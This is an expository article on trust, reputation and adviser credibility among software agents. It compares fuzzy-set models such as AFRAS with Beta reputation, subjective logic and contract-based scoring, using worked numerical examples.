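# Fuzzy methods for judging trust and building credibility among software agents

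## What trust, reputation and credibility mean between software agents

A software agent is a program that acts for its owner without step-by-step instructions. A purchasing agent, for instance, may search for suppliers, negotiate terms, pay, and check what arrives. It deals with programs that work for other owners and has to estimate which of them will do what they promise. Research on computational trust and reputation provides methods for making that estimate. Some assign each possible partner a simple score, and others assign a probability. Fuzzy methods use categories without sharp boundaries, such as "reliable" or "late".

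### Open systems and the limits of contracts

The estimate matters most in an open multi-agent system, where autonomous programs with different owners can join and leave at any time. File-sharing networks and automated online markets are typical examples. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, in *Developing an Integrated Trust and Reputation Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, infer from this free movement and divided ownership that the agents are likely to be unreliable and self-interested, that no agent can know everything about its environment, and that no central authority can control all the agents.

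A contract protects an agent only if somebody can find the party that broke it and make that party pay. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) describes a seller that delivers low-quality goods, leaves the system as soon as it is paid, and comes back later under a new identity. The buyer still has a valid claim, but it is against a name that nobody uses any more.

Contracts also fail for more ordinary reasons. A provider (the agent under consideration as a partner) may mean well but lack the capacity. The terms may also be ambiguous. *Towards Usage Policies for Fuzzy Inference Methodologies for Trust and QoS Assessment*, by Schmidt, Steele and Dillon, scores every contract term for clarity after the deal is over, because some ambiguities show up only then. Many failures are a matter of degree. As Ramchurn and colleagues point out, a slight delay is poor cooperation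 rather than complete defection, and a single deadline cannot express the difference.

Another remedy is to design the market's rules so that agents gain nothing by cheating, but this works only up to a point. In an English auction, bidders call out their bids in public, so the auctioneer cannot tamper with them, but the bidders have no reason to reveal what the goods are worth to them. Rules that force honesty can make the market less efficient or require an impractical amount of computation, and no rule can make an incompetent provider competent. Ramchurn and colleagues therefore treat market rules and individual judgement as complements. The rules prevent some kinds of cheating, and each agent needs a trust model for the risks that remain.

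One definition of trust is a belief that the other party will do what it says, or will reciprocate, even though it could gain more by defecting. Huynh and colleagues define trust as the subjective probability that another agent will perform a particular action, assessed before the first agent can monitor the action and in a situation where the action affects it. Under both definitions, the trusting agent takes a risk, so an agent that could monitor every action or had nothing at stake would not need trust. The definitions differ on what kind of quantity trust is, and fuzzy methods are relevant to that disagreement.

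### Direct trust, reputation and credibility

The evaluating agent is the one that must decide whether to deal with a provider. Its direct trust in a provider is the estimate it forms from its own dealings with that provider. Collecting this evidence takes time and failed purchases, and the agent has none for a provider it has never dealt with. A provider that knows how a particular customer rates it can also manipulate the evidence by behaving well for that customer alone.

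Reputation is an estimate of a provider based on reports from many agents. It lets an agent judge providers it has never dealt with, but it relies on hearsay. The agents that supply the reports are called advisers. An adviser's credibility is how far its reports deserve belief, which is separate from how well it performs services.

That last distinction is easy to miss. Suppose a courier delivers 19 of every 20 parcels on time (an illustrative figure) but falsely tells everyone who asks that its two rivals lose parcels. A customer's direct trust in the courier is justifiably high, and so is the courier's reputation, because its other customers report what they saw. Its credibility should be close to zero, at least on the subject of couriers. An evaluating agent that uses one number to judge both the courier's service and its claims will believe the lies because the courier delivers reliably,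 and the two honest rivals will lose business.

Many early reputation systems kept a single number, which assumes that whoever serves well probably also reports honestly. Swamynathan, Zhao and Almeroth (2005) call this assumption correlated trust in *Decoupling Service and Feedback Trust in a Peer-to-Peer Reputation System*. They simulated 50,000 transactions among 500 members of a file-sharing network and compared the single number with a pair of ratings, one for service and one for feedback. When every member was either honest in both roles or dishonest in both, the two designs performed about equally well, with a small edge for the pair. They then added strategic members. Half gave good service and false reports, like the courier, and half gave bad service and honest reports. With these members in the network, the separate ratings led to far fewer bad transactions.

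Swamynathan and colleagues designed those strategic members to make the single number fail, so we can infer little about any real market from the size of the gain. But false reports can have an ordinary motive. Xiong and Liu, in *A Reputation-Based Trust Model for Peer-to-Peer eCommerce Communities*, name jealousy as one reason for them, and observe that a provider that satisfies every customer may still receive many. The other half of the strategic group delivers badly, but an agent that delivers badly may still judge others accurately, and an evaluating agent that ignores its reports loses good evidence.

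### Fuzzy sets, labels and rules

Much of the evidence about a provider is a matter of degree. A parcel due at noon might arrive at two o'clock, the next morning, or a week later. An ordinary set of late deliveries needs a cutoff, such as 24 hours. A parcel 23 hours overdue then counts as punctual, while parcels 25 hours and a month overdue count as equally late.

A fuzzy set does without the line. It is a set to which things belong to a degree between 0 and 1, and its membership function gives the degree for each value. To picture the function for "late", imagine a graph with hours of delay along the bottom and degree of membership up the side. The curve starts at 0 for a parcel that arrives on the hour, climbs in a straight line, reaches 1 at 48 hours and stays there. In symbols, for a delay of $d$ hours,

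$$\mu_{\text{late}}(d) = \min(1,\ d/48).$$

If lateness rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 48 hours, a parcel 12 hours overdue is late to degree 0.25, and one 36 hours overdue to degree 0.75. The 48 hours are only an example, and a florist would use a much steeper curve than a furniture dealer.

Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, introduced the idea with the set of numbers "much greater than 1", to which 5 belongs to degree 0.01, 10 to degree 0.2, 100 to degree 0.95, and 500 to degree 1. He called such a description precise, albeit subjective. The description assigns exactly one degree to each number, but someone else could have chosen different degrees.

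Zadeh also extended the usual operations on sets. The degree to which something is *not* in a set is 1 minus its degree of membership. The degree of "A and B" is the smaller of the two degrees, and the degree of "A or B" is the larger. If a parcel is late to degree 0.25 and damaged to degree 0.6, it is "late and damaged" to degree 0.25 and "late or damaged" to degree 0.6. When every degree is 0 or 1, these operations give the same answers as ordinary logic.

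A degree of membership measures how well a word fits, so it is not a probability, although the numbers look alike. The parcel that is late to degree 0.25 does not have a 25% chance of being late, because it has already arrived and the buyer knows the time to the minute. The 0.25 is how well the word "late" fits. Zadeh attributes this imprecision to the lack of sharply defined criteria for membership, not to random variables. The arithmetic also differs. A parcel 24 hours overdue is late to degree 0.5 and not late to degree 0.5, so by the rule for "and" it is "late and not late" to degree 0.5, whereas the probability of an event together with its opposite is always zero.

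"Late" is one of several labels for a delay. A quantity whose values are words is called a linguistic variable, and each word has its own membership function. Neighbouring functions usually overlap. If "on time" has degree 1 at no delay and falls to 0 at 24 hours (again illustrative), the parcel that came 12 hours late is on time to degree 0.5 and late to degree 0.25. The two degrees need not add up to 1.

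Labels make it possible to write rules in near-ordinary language:

> IF delivery is late AND the goods are sound THEN trust is medium.

A fuzzy inference system is a set of such rules that turns input numbers into an output number. Each rule counts to the degree that its conditions hold, and a final step, defuzzification, reduces the combined result to a single figure. Schmidt and colleagues see the main attraction as letting an owner who knows the trade but not much mathematics put that knowledge into an agent directly. But the output is only as sensible as the curves and rules the owner chose.

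### Where the field came from

Zadeh, an electrical engineer at Berkeley, wrote the 1965 paper with pattern recognition and information processing in mind, and it did not discuss trust between programs. Looking back in 1980, Zadeh informally described a fuzzy set as a class with unsharp boundaries and listed applications from industrial process control to medical diagnosis.

In the doctoral thesis *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, Marsh (1994) criticised designers of multi-agent systems for assuming that their agents were trustworthy. That assumption works in a laboratory, where the researcher owns all the agents, but fails once strangers' agents, some of them malicious, join in. Marsh proposed a formalism with deliberately simple mathematics that a programmer could build into an agent. It distinguishes general trust in another agent from trust in that agent in a given situation,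 and it sets a threshold for cooperation. Marsh tried it on a small population of simulated agents.

The two lines met around 2000. Carbo Rubiera, Molina López and Dávila Muro (2001) proposed agents that hold an explicitly fuzzy reputation of one another, built from their own past experience and from recommendations. In a follow-up, Carbo, Molina and Davila, in *Comparing predictions of SPORAS vs. a Fuzzy Reputation System*, gave their reasons. Buyers judge sellers against expectations that are themselves vague, an agent in an open system sees only part of what happens, and nobody can assume that competitors are benevolent. Their system, AFRAS, stores each reputation as a trapezium-shaped membership function, so that the shape can separate a very reliable but irregular merchant from a steadier one that is slightly less reliable. (They use "reputation" for the blend of direct dealings and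 recommendations. The vocabulary varies from paper to paper.)

In REGRET, a model Jordi Sabater and Carles Sierra published in the same years, an agent rates each aspect of a deal between −1 and +1. A buyer might rate the delivery date −0.5 and the price +1, and fuzzy reasoning then combines such impressions into one.

These early models handled vagueness better than lies. Ramchurn and colleagues objected that REGRET relies on reports from cooperative witnesses and does not handle strategic lying. The first tests of AFRAS against SPORAS, an older non-fuzzy mechanism, involved no recommendations. FIRE, the non-fuzzy model of Huynh and colleagues, was meant to withstand lying, but its first tests assumed that all agents exchanged information honestly. A separate measure of reporter credibility came later, in the doctoral thesis *Trust and reputation in open multi-agent systems* (2006).

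In *Fuzzy trust evaluation and credibility development in multi-agent systems*, Schmidt, Steele and colleagues (2007) combined a fuzzy trust evaluation, which each owner can customise, with a review of the finished deal and an adjustment of the advisers' credibility.

Fuzzy logic has since become one approach among many. Song and Barber (2026), in *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks*, sort current trust models into ten families and place fuzzy logic with the methods for subjectivity and uncertainty. They find that the field has moved towards machine learning over the past decade. Their survey covers trust between human users, but work on agents built on large language models has revived the older questions about software agents. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), on repeated negotiations among several such agents, starts from the risk that self-interested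 agents may defect or misrepresent their behaviour. *Σ-Mem* (2026), on a memory for the reliability of fellow agents, traces its lineage to REGRET and FIRE. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026), each agent combines first-hand evidence about its peers with testimony from others, which correspond to direct trust and reputation, and the testimony can shift the first-hand view but not overwhelm it.

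### The cycle, and a running example

In Schmidt and colleagues' design, the evaluating agent collects evidence from its own records and from advisers, infers a trust value for each candidate provider, and chooses one. After the deal, it compares what the provider delivered with what the contract promised. It then updates its trust in the provider and raises or lowers each adviser's credibility according to how close that adviser's opinion came to the outcome. The agent uses these updated values in its next decision.

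This example uses illustrative numbers to show how the loop works. A buyer agent needs a supplier and has two candidates, North and South. It has dealt with North 10 times, with 7 good results and 3 bad ones. It has never dealt with South, so it asks three advisers. Ratings and credibility both run from 0 to 1.

| Adviser | Credibility with the buyer | Rating of South |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 |
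| B | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The most credible adviser rates South lowest, and the least credible rates it highest. The two candidates score almost the same before any weighting, since North has been good in 0.7 of its dealings and the unweighted average of South's three ratings is 0.68. The choice therefore depends on how much ten first-hand dealings should count against three second-hand opinions, and on how far the buyer should discount adviser C.

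## Choosing between fuzzy sets, probabilities and plain scores

The buyer in the running example has had 7 good dealings with North and 3 bad ones. It has to store that record in some form before it can compare North with anyone else, and every form keeps only part of the evidence.

### Scores and probabilities

The simplest score is the number of good dealings minus the number of bad ones, divided by the total. It runs from −1 to 1. In *Fuzzy Trust for Peer-to-Peer Systems*, Griffiths, Chao and Younas compute one such score for each aspect of a deal, such as cost or timeliness. North, with 7 good dealings and 3 bad ones, scores (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. It would also score 0.4 with 70 good and 30 bad, although the buyer would know far more about it. A provider with a single good dealing scores 1. Griffiths and colleagues therefore keep the number of dealings as a separate measure of confidence,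 and their agents use a default value when that number is too low.

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, treat the record as evidence about an unknown probability. Suppose that North has some fixed chance $p$ of performing well in any one dealing, and that the buyer starts by regarding every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After $r$ good dealings and $s$ bad ones, Bayes' rule turns that flat curve into a beta distribution, whose height at each $p$ is proportional to $p^r(1-p)^s$. Its average is

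$$E = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

For North this gives 8/12 = 0.667, which is the share of good dealings the buyer should expect in future. The formula works as if the buyer had begun with one imaginary good dealing and one imaginary bad one. These pull the estimate towards 0.5, but the pull weakens as real dealings accumulate, so 70 good dealings and 30 bad ones give 71/102 = 0.696. The curve also narrows, from a standard deviation of 0.13 after ten dealings to 0.045 after a hundred.

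Jøsang and Ismail also rescale the estimate to run from −1 to 1, which gives $(r-s)/(r+s+2)$, the plain score with 2 added to the denominator. North's score drops only from 0.4 to 0.333, but the score of the provider with one good dealing drops from 1 to 0.333.

### A separate number for ignorance

On the Beta estimate, that provider ties with North: one good dealing and no bad ones also give 2/3. Subjective logic separates the two. It represents an opinion by a belief $b$, a disbelief $d$ and an uncertainty $u$ that add up to 1. Jøsang (2013), in *Subjective Logic*, derives them from the same counts:

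$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}.$$

$W$ is the weight of the starting assumption and normally equals 2. The table applies the three methods to four illustrative records.

| Good, bad | Plain score | Beta estimate | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 3 (North) | 0.4 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| 70, 30 | 0.4 | 0.696 | 0.686 | 0.294 | 0.02 |
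| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.667 |
| 0, 0 (South) | none | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An opinion also has a base rate $a$, the probability that the buyer would assign with no evidence. The expected probability is $b + au$, which equals the Beta estimate when $a$ is 0.5. If the buyer knows that 80% of suppliers in this market perform well (an illustrative figure), it can set $a$ to 0.8. South's expected probability then rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and North's from 0.667 to 0.717. If North's figure were based on a hundred dealings, the new base rate would hardly change it.

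In *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, Jøsang ranks the less uncertain of two opinions higher when both have the same expected probability, so North beats the provider with one good dealing. He supports this with a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think red is more likely. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. A preference for known odds explains both choices. This is evidence about how people choose, but only weak evidence about how a software agent should. An agent that expects many more dealings may do better to try the less familiar provider, because it will learn more from the result.

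The uncertainty $u$ depends only on the number of dealings. Ten good dealings give 0.167, and so do five good and five bad. Jøsang, Cho and Chen therefore distinguish vacuity (a lack of evidence) from dissonance (conflicting evidence) in *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*. They use "vagueness" for evidence that fits several outcomes without separating them, such as a report that a parcel was "either late or damaged". Fuzzy sets deal with a different kind of vagueness, in the meaning of a word such as "late".

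### The shape of a fuzzy reputation

Counting requires the buyer to call each dealing good or bad. Jøsang and Ismail relax this by letting the buyer split a dealing, so that a partly satisfactory one adds 0.5 to each count. But if another provider makes ten mediocre deliveries and the buyer counts each as 0.7 good and 0.3 bad, the totals are 7 and 3, the same as for North, which delivered well seven times and failed three times. The two providers would then have identical rows in the table.

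The trapezium in the AFRAS model of Carbo and colleagues can distinguish such providers. It is defined by four numbers on a scale from 0 to 100. Membership is 0 up to the first number, rises in a straight line to 1 at the second, stays at 1 until the third, and falls back to 0 at the fourth. The trapezium's position shows how good the provider's results usually are, and its slopes show how consistent those results are.

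For example, one provider might be very reliable but irregular, with a reputation trapezium that has corners at 55, 80, 95 and 100 and a gentle slope on the left. Another might be less reliable but regular, with corners at 70, 74, 78 and 82 and steep sides. A result of 65 fits the irregular provider's reputation to degree 0.4 and the regular provider's to degree 0. A buyer that cannot use anything below 70 has reason to choose the regular provider, even though the irregular provider's typical results are better.

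The trapezium's slopes are ambiguous because AFRAS flattens a side when a result falls far from what the buyer expected. A gentle slope may mean that the provider is erratic, that it has recently changed, or that the buyer misjudged it from the start. The trapezium also doesn't record the number of dealings, so a buyer cannot tell from the shape alone whether it is based on ten or a hundred.

### Distrust, untrust, undistrust and trust

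The buyer must then turn its estimate into a decision. Marsh divided the scale from −1 to 1 into three regions. Distrust covers the negative values and means that the agent expects the other to act against its interests, which is stronger than lacking trust. Untrust runs from zero up to the threshold for cooperation and means that the agent thinks well of the other, but not well enough to deal with it. Trust lies above the threshold. If the buyer sets its threshold at 0.5 (again illustrative), North's score of 0.4 falls in the region of untrust and the buyer does not order.

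Griffiths and colleagues add a fourth region, undistrust, for trust that is below zero but not low enough to support a firm conclusion. A provider with 4 good dealings and 6 bad ones, and so a score of −0.2, might belong there. The distinction matters because one of their example rules rejects a distrusted provider even when it advertises high quality at a medium cost, and a slightly negative record is not enough to justify that.

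Sharp borders between the regions would bring back the problem of the 24-hour cutoff, since a provider at 0.49 would count as untrusted and one at 0.51 as trusted. Griffiths and colleagues instead use overlapping fuzzy sets for the regions, and add "high distrust" and "high trust" at the ends. But the sets still lie along a single line. On the stretched Beta scale, a provider with 50 good and 50 bad dealings scores zero, the same as a stranger.

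### Type-2 and intuitionistic fuzzy sets

An ordinary fuzzy set gives each value exactly one degree of membership, which may be more precise than anyone's understanding of a word like "late". Suppose one owner of an agent considers a parcel fully late when it is 48 hours overdue, and another owner of the same agent says 24. An interval type-2 fuzzy set represents both views with a lower and an upper membership function, and assigns each value the interval between them. A parcel 12 hours overdue is then late to a degree between 0.25 and 0.5. This requires a second curve for every label and an extra calculation at the end to reduce the interval-valued result to one number.

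Intuitionistic fuzzy sets, which Krassimir Atanassov introduced in the 1980s, give each item a degree of membership $\mu$ and a separate degree of non-membership $\nu$. The two can add up to less than 1, and the remainder, $1-\mu-\nu$, is the hesitation. In an ordinary fuzzy set, non-membership is always $1-\mu$, so there is no hesitation. The buyer might give North a membership of 0.583 in the set of reliable providers and a non-membership of 0.25, which leaves a hesitation of 0.167. These numbers can be reused from subjective logic because they add up to 1 in both methods, but here they describe how well the word "reliable" fits North rather than whether a definite statement is true.

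Any pair $\mu$ and $\nu$ can be rewritten as the interval from $\mu$ to $1-\nu$, which for North runs from 0.583 to 0.75. The two extensions therefore carry the same information about a single item, and the choice between them depends on where the numbers come from. Separate degrees suit evidence that arrives as praise and complaints, while intervals are better when people disagree about what a label covers. In both cases somebody has to choose the width of the gap, whereas in subjective logic the number of dealings determines the uncertainty.

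### Is trust vague or uncertain?

The buyer can use a probability to express how likely North is to deal well next week, and a degree of membership to express how well "reliable" describes a record of 7 good dealings out of 10. Even if the buyer knows everything North has ever done, it may still hesitate to call that record "reliable". *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) concludes from this difference that probability and fuzzy logic do not compete. Jøsang similarly distinguishes fuzzy logic, which applies exact measures to vague statements, from subjective logic, which applies uncertain measures to exact statements.

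This does not settle what an agent's trust value should measure. The underlying dispute goes back to the expert systems of the 1980s, before most research on trust between agents. Several conference papers from that period went online only in 2013.

*Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (Dubois and Prade, 2013) quotes some defenders of probability who called the newer theories of uncertainty "at best unnecessary, and at worst misleading". One of their main arguments concerns consistency: only degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability protect an agent from a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. *Uncertain Reasoning Using Maximum Entropy Inference* (2013) takes this argument from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose an agent believes to degree 0.7 that North will deliver on time and to degree 0.5 that it will not.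 If the agent bets on these beliefs, it will pay 70 for a ticket worth 100 if North is on time, and 50 for a ticket worth 100 if North is not. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent pays 120, gets back 100 and loses 20 whatever North does.

De Finetti also gave a version without gambling. It penalises each belief by the square of its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Beliefs of 0.7 that North will be on time and 0.5 that it will be late receive a total penalty of 0.34 if North is on time and 0.74 if it is late. Beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1, receive a lower penalty in both cases, 0.32 and 0.72.

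The argument is strong for predictions but weak elsewhere. Nobody can bet on whether a parcel that arrived 12 hours late was "really" late, because no later event will settle the question. *Uncertain Reasoning Using Maximum Entropy Inference* accepts this and allows that some version of fuzzy logic may suit statements that are themselves vague, but it objects to using fuzzy logic for ordinary ignorance.

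Probabilities also have a meaning that an agent can check. Of the dealings to which it gave a 70% chance of success, about 70% should have succeeded. Estimates that pass this test are called calibrated. No comparable test exists for the claim that a provider is "reliable to degree 0.7". *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (2013) similarly notes that some early expert systems used numbers with only a rule-of-thumb justification and no precise meaning.

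Using a formula from probability theory still does not guarantee calibrated estimates. The Beta estimate assumes that a provider's chance of performing well stays fixed, and it starts every unknown provider at 0.5, which is too low in a market where most providers are honest. Liu (2018) lists the choice of a starting assumption as an open problem in *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective*. This choice matters most when there is little evidence, and Liu cites a study of five months of eBay transactions in which 89% of buyer–seller pairs dealt with each other only once.

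Advocates of fuzzy methods reply that much of what an agent knows about its partners is not a forecast. *FRTRUST* (2014), a fuzzy trust model for shared computing networks, starts from the idea that trust is "not a black-and-white commodity" and that a verbal label captures it well. Carbo and colleagues add that agents' owners find it hard to state an exact threshold for "reputable enough to buy from" and will be uncomfortable with bare numbers when the agent explains what it did.

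Probability methods can also handle degrees, by using more than two outcomes. The Dirichlet distribution, which Liu surveys, extends the beta distribution to any number of grades. If two of North's three bad deliveries came late and one never came, and the buyer adds one imaginary dealing for each of the three outcomes, the chance of an on-time delivery is 8/13, or 0.615. It has dropped from 0.667 only because the buyer split "bad" in two. Jøsang gives an extreme case with a hundred possible outcomes, where an event that has happened a hundred times out of a hundred gets a probability of only about one half. The remedy is to keep $W$ at 2 and set the base rates by hand. With a base rate of 0.5 for "on time", North's estimate returns to 0.667. But each grade still has a sharp boundary, so somebody must decide where "late" begins.

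Verbal reports are the hardest case. An adviser may say that South "usually" delivers on time. *The Estimation of Subjective Probabilities via Categorical Judgments of Uncertainty* (2013) describes a method for questioning the speaker about what such a word means and then turning it into a fuzzy number between 0 and 100%. A probabilist could instead assume that "usually" stands for an exact percentage that the listener does not know, and assign probabilities to the possible percentages. That works if the speaker had a percentage in mind. The two sides really disagree about speakers who had none, because then there is no hidden fact for the probabilities to describe.

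Probability can describe more than randomness. The Beta curve for North, for example, describes a buyer's ignorance of a quantity that is fixed, not random. *Fuzziness, Indeterminacy and Soft Sets* (2022) therefore goes too far in claiming that probability deals effectively only with randomness, and that this makes probabilistic logic subordinate to fuzzy logic. Dubois and Prade make the more defensible claim that probability measures leave out partial ignorance, imprecision and vagueness, and that other theories can cover these without rejecting the laws of probability where they apply.

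### Combining the two

Zadeh proposed calculating the probability of a fuzzy event by multiplying each outcome's probability by its degree of membership and adding the results. Suppose North delivers on time with probability 0.7, 12 hours late with probability 0.2 and 48 hours late with probability 0.1. With the earlier curve for "late", the probability of a late delivery is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.15. Because the sum merges chance and degree, a provider that is always about seven hours late also gets 0.15. *A Fundamental Probabilistic Fuzzy Logic Framework Suitable for Causal Reasoning* (2022) argues that Zadeh's theory cannot handle questions that join an exact event to a vague one, such as the probability that a number drawn from 1 to 10 is 3 and that 3 is low.

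*Fuzzy Logic and Probability* (2013) distinguishes probability from degree of truth. The statement "North will deliver on time" is either true or false, and it has some probability of being true. "North will *probably* deliver on time" is a vague statement whose degree of truth is that probability. An agent can then compute with probabilities and still apply fuzzy rules to words like "probably".

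Jøsang converts numbers to words differently, using a grid of nine labels for likelihood and five for certainty. A label such as "unlikely and very uncertain" is available when the base rate is one third but not when it is two thirds, because with so little evidence the higher base rate keeps the expected probability too high to be called unlikely. He calls these categories fuzzy, although each covers a definite range.

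Combining fuzzy rules with probabilities can also go wrong. *An Advanced Certain Trust Model Using Fuzzy Logic and Probabilistic Logic theory* (Nafi, Kar and colleagues, 2013) computes a provider's average rating and the certainty of that rating from counts, and feeds both into 25 fuzzy rules. One rule gives low trust to a provider with a low rating and average certainty, but the next gives average trust to a provider with a low rating and high certainty. The buyer therefore trusts a provider more as it becomes surer that the provider performs badly. This happens because the rules count certainty in the provider's favour, although certainty describes the evidence and not the provider.

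### Conditions that favour each choice

A plain score is enough when the buyer has dealt with all its candidates many times and about equally often. It takes almost no computation, and an owner can check it by hand. When the records are short or unequal, it will favour a provider that has had one lucky delivery.

A probability is the better choice when outcomes are clear and money depends on them. If a good delivery earns the buyer 100 and a bad one loses it 150 (illustrative sums), ordering is profitable on average only when the chance of success is above 0.6. North's 0.667 is above that threshold, but only by about half its standard deviation of 0.13. A degree of membership in "reliable" could not replace the 0.667 in this calculation. The extra numbers in subjective logic are worth having when records are short, or when the agent must treat a stranger differently from a provider with a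 mixed record. The simple Beta formula also needs little computation, but Liu warns that more general Bayesian models, which can follow changes in behaviour, may need too much for small devices.

Fuzzy sets suit evidence that comes as words or grades. They also suit owners who can express what they want as rules but have too little data to estimate probabilities. A trapezoidal fuzzy set is useful when a provider's consistency matters as much as its average. Type-2 and intuitionistic fuzzy sets make sense only if someone can explain the source of the extra uncertainty they represent. If an agent has both counts and verbal judgements, it can estimate probabilities from the counts and then apply fuzzy labels, as long as it keeps the number of dealings with each label.

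## Scoring an agent's own experience of a provider

The Beta estimate for North is 0.667 regardless of the order of its ten dealings. If the three bad dealings came last, North may be getting worse and the buyer would want a lower estimate, whereas if they came first, North may have fixed an early problem. A method for computing direct trust therefore has to set how much weight the latest result gets relative to older ones. It also has to define a good result.

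### Moving an old reputation towards the latest rating

In AFRAS, the buyer rates each purchase from 0 to 100 and mixes the rating with the reputation it already holds. Carbo and colleagues compute the new reputation as

$$R_i = \frac{\Phi R_{i-1} + (2-\Phi) S_i}{2},$$

where $R_{i-1}$ is the old reputation, $S_i$ is the latest rating, and $\Phi$ is a number from 0 to 1 that they call remembrance. When $\Phi$ is 1, the old reputation and the latest rating count equally. When it is 0, the rating replaces the reputation entirely. The latest rating thus always has at least half the weight.

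AFRAS also updates remembrance after each purchase, setting it to $(\Phi+\Delta)/2$, where $\Delta$ is the similarity between the rating and the reputation, computed from the overlap of their fuzzy sets. A perfect prediction moves remembrance halfway to 1, and a complete mismatch halves it.

Suppose a provider with a reputation of 80 starts delivering at a level of 24, and the buyer's remembrance is 0.8 (an illustrative value). If we treat each trapezium as a single number, the first bad purchase gives (0.8 × 80 + 1.2 × 24)/2 = 46.4. The mismatch is complete, so remembrance drops to 0.4. The second bad purchase gives (0.4 × 46.4 + 1.6 × 24)/2 = 28.5. If remembrance had stayed at 0.8, the reputation would have been 33.

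When a result is surprising, AFRAS flattens the side of the trapezium that faces it. It does this by moving the nearest corner towards the matching corner of the rating, by a fraction $1-\Delta$ of the distance between them. After a complete mismatch, the corner moves the whole way, and the trapezium stretches to cover the bad result. A second rating of 24 then falls partly inside what the buyer expects, so remembrance drops less than the first time.

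The buyer has only one remembrance value for all providers, so a failure by North makes the buyer react more sharply to South's next delivery. Carbo and colleagues wanted to imitate the general caution people feel after a disappointment, and a single value also saves computation. They admit a separate value for each provider would probably work better.

SPORAS, the older method compared with AFRAS, becomes less responsive as evidence accumulates. It divides each correction by a factor that grows with the number of ratings considered, and it further shrinks corrections to very high reputations. A merchant with a long, excellent record therefore loses little reputation when it first cheats.

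Carbo and colleagues ran both methods on the same 120 purchases, spread at random over 10 merchants. In the first simulation, each merchant's quality varied around a fixed value with a standard deviation of 3.33 points. The two methods approached the true qualities at about the same speed, and AFRAS's small advantage was not significant. In the second simulation, one merchant's quality dropped from 80 to 24 after the fortieth purchase. AFRAS lowered this merchant's reputation sooner, which matters because the buyer would have dealt with the merchant only about eight times after the drop.

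The second simulation suited a method that reacts quickly. The merchants hardly varied from one sale to the next, and the one large drop was permanent, so AFRAS never did worse by overreacting to a one-off bad sale.

The result also does not show that the fuzzy sets helped. Carbo and Molina-Lopez (2010), in *An extension of a fuzzy reputation agent trust model (AFRAS)*, report that AFRAS came twelfth of 17 in a 2006 competition in which agents appraised paintings and bought opinions from one another. They built a copy that used ordinary numbers in place of fuzzy sets and a simple difference in place of the overlap. Over 50 games, the fuzzy version earned 2,812 on average and the copy 2,704. The gap of 108 is smaller than its standard error of 157. The speed of AFRAS may well come from the changing weight, which works just as well with plain numbers.

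### Measuring results against the contract

AFRAS takes a rating as input but doesn't specify where it comes from. Ramchurn, Jennings and colleagues (2004), in *Devising a Trust Model for Multi-Agent Interactions Using Confidence and Reputation*, derive it from the contract. For each term, such as the delivery date, the buyer has a utility function that assigns every possible result a value between 0 and 1. The score is the utility of the actual result minus the utility of the promised one. If the buyer values delivery on Monday at 0.9 and delivery on Wednesday at 0.4, a parcel promised for Monday that arrives on Wednesday scores −0.5.

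The buyer also considers unwritten expectations when scoring a provider. A buyer from a country where shops always gift-wrap may be disappointed by a plain carton, even though the contract did not mention wrapping. But the buyer ignores any term that a market institution enforces with full compensation, because a provider that keeps such a promise may only be avoiding the penalty.

The model uses the fuzzy labels Bad, Average and Good for these gains and losses. Each agent can use its own words for them, so one agent's "late" and another's "very late" may both mean Bad. For example, membership in Good could rise in a straight line from 0 at no deviation to 1 at a gain of 0.5, and membership in Bad could rise the same way for losses. Membership in Average could be 1 at no deviation and fall to 0 at a gain or loss of 0.6.

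The buyer then holds a confidence level for each label, and each level cuts out a range of results. In the example that Ramchurn and colleagues use, the levels are 0.6 for Good, 0.25 for Average and 0 for Bad. On the curves above:

- Good reaches 0.6 only for gains of 0.3 or more.
- Average is at least 0.25 for anything between a loss of 0.45 and a gain of 0.45.
- Bad is at least 0 everywhere, so it excludes nothing.

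Only gains between 0.3 and 0.45 meet all three conditions, and this is the range that the buyer expects.

The confidence levels come from the buyer's records. One method computes a 95% confidence interval around the average deviation in past dealings, $\bar{x} \pm 1.96\,s/\sqrt{N}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation and $N$ the number of dealings. The confidence in a label is the smaller of the label's degrees of membership at the two ends of the interval.

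Suppose that North's seven good deliveries matched the contract exactly and that each of the three bad ones lost 0.5. The average is −0.15 and the interval runs from −0.3 to almost 0. This gives a confidence of 0.5 in Average and practically 0 in the other two labels. When the buyer converts these levels back into a range, it gets −0.3 to 0.3, which includes gains that North never delivered, because Average covers gains and losses equally. The added gains don't affect North's trust here, which is 1 minus the largest loss in the range, or 0.7.

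Ramchurn and colleagues call that largest loss the maximum expected loss, but it is a cautious estimate of the average result, and a single delivery can lose more. Three of North's ten deliveries lost 0.5, well outside the interval. After 100 dealings with the same share of failures, the interval would shrink to between −0.195 and −0.105, and trust would rise to about 0.8, although North would be no more reliable than before.

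The second method replaces one end of the interval with an average weighted towards recent dealings and those with similar terms. Ramchurn and colleagues suggest a weighting that declines slowly with age, so a dealing recorded halfway between the start of the clock and the present still counts 71% as much as one recorded now.

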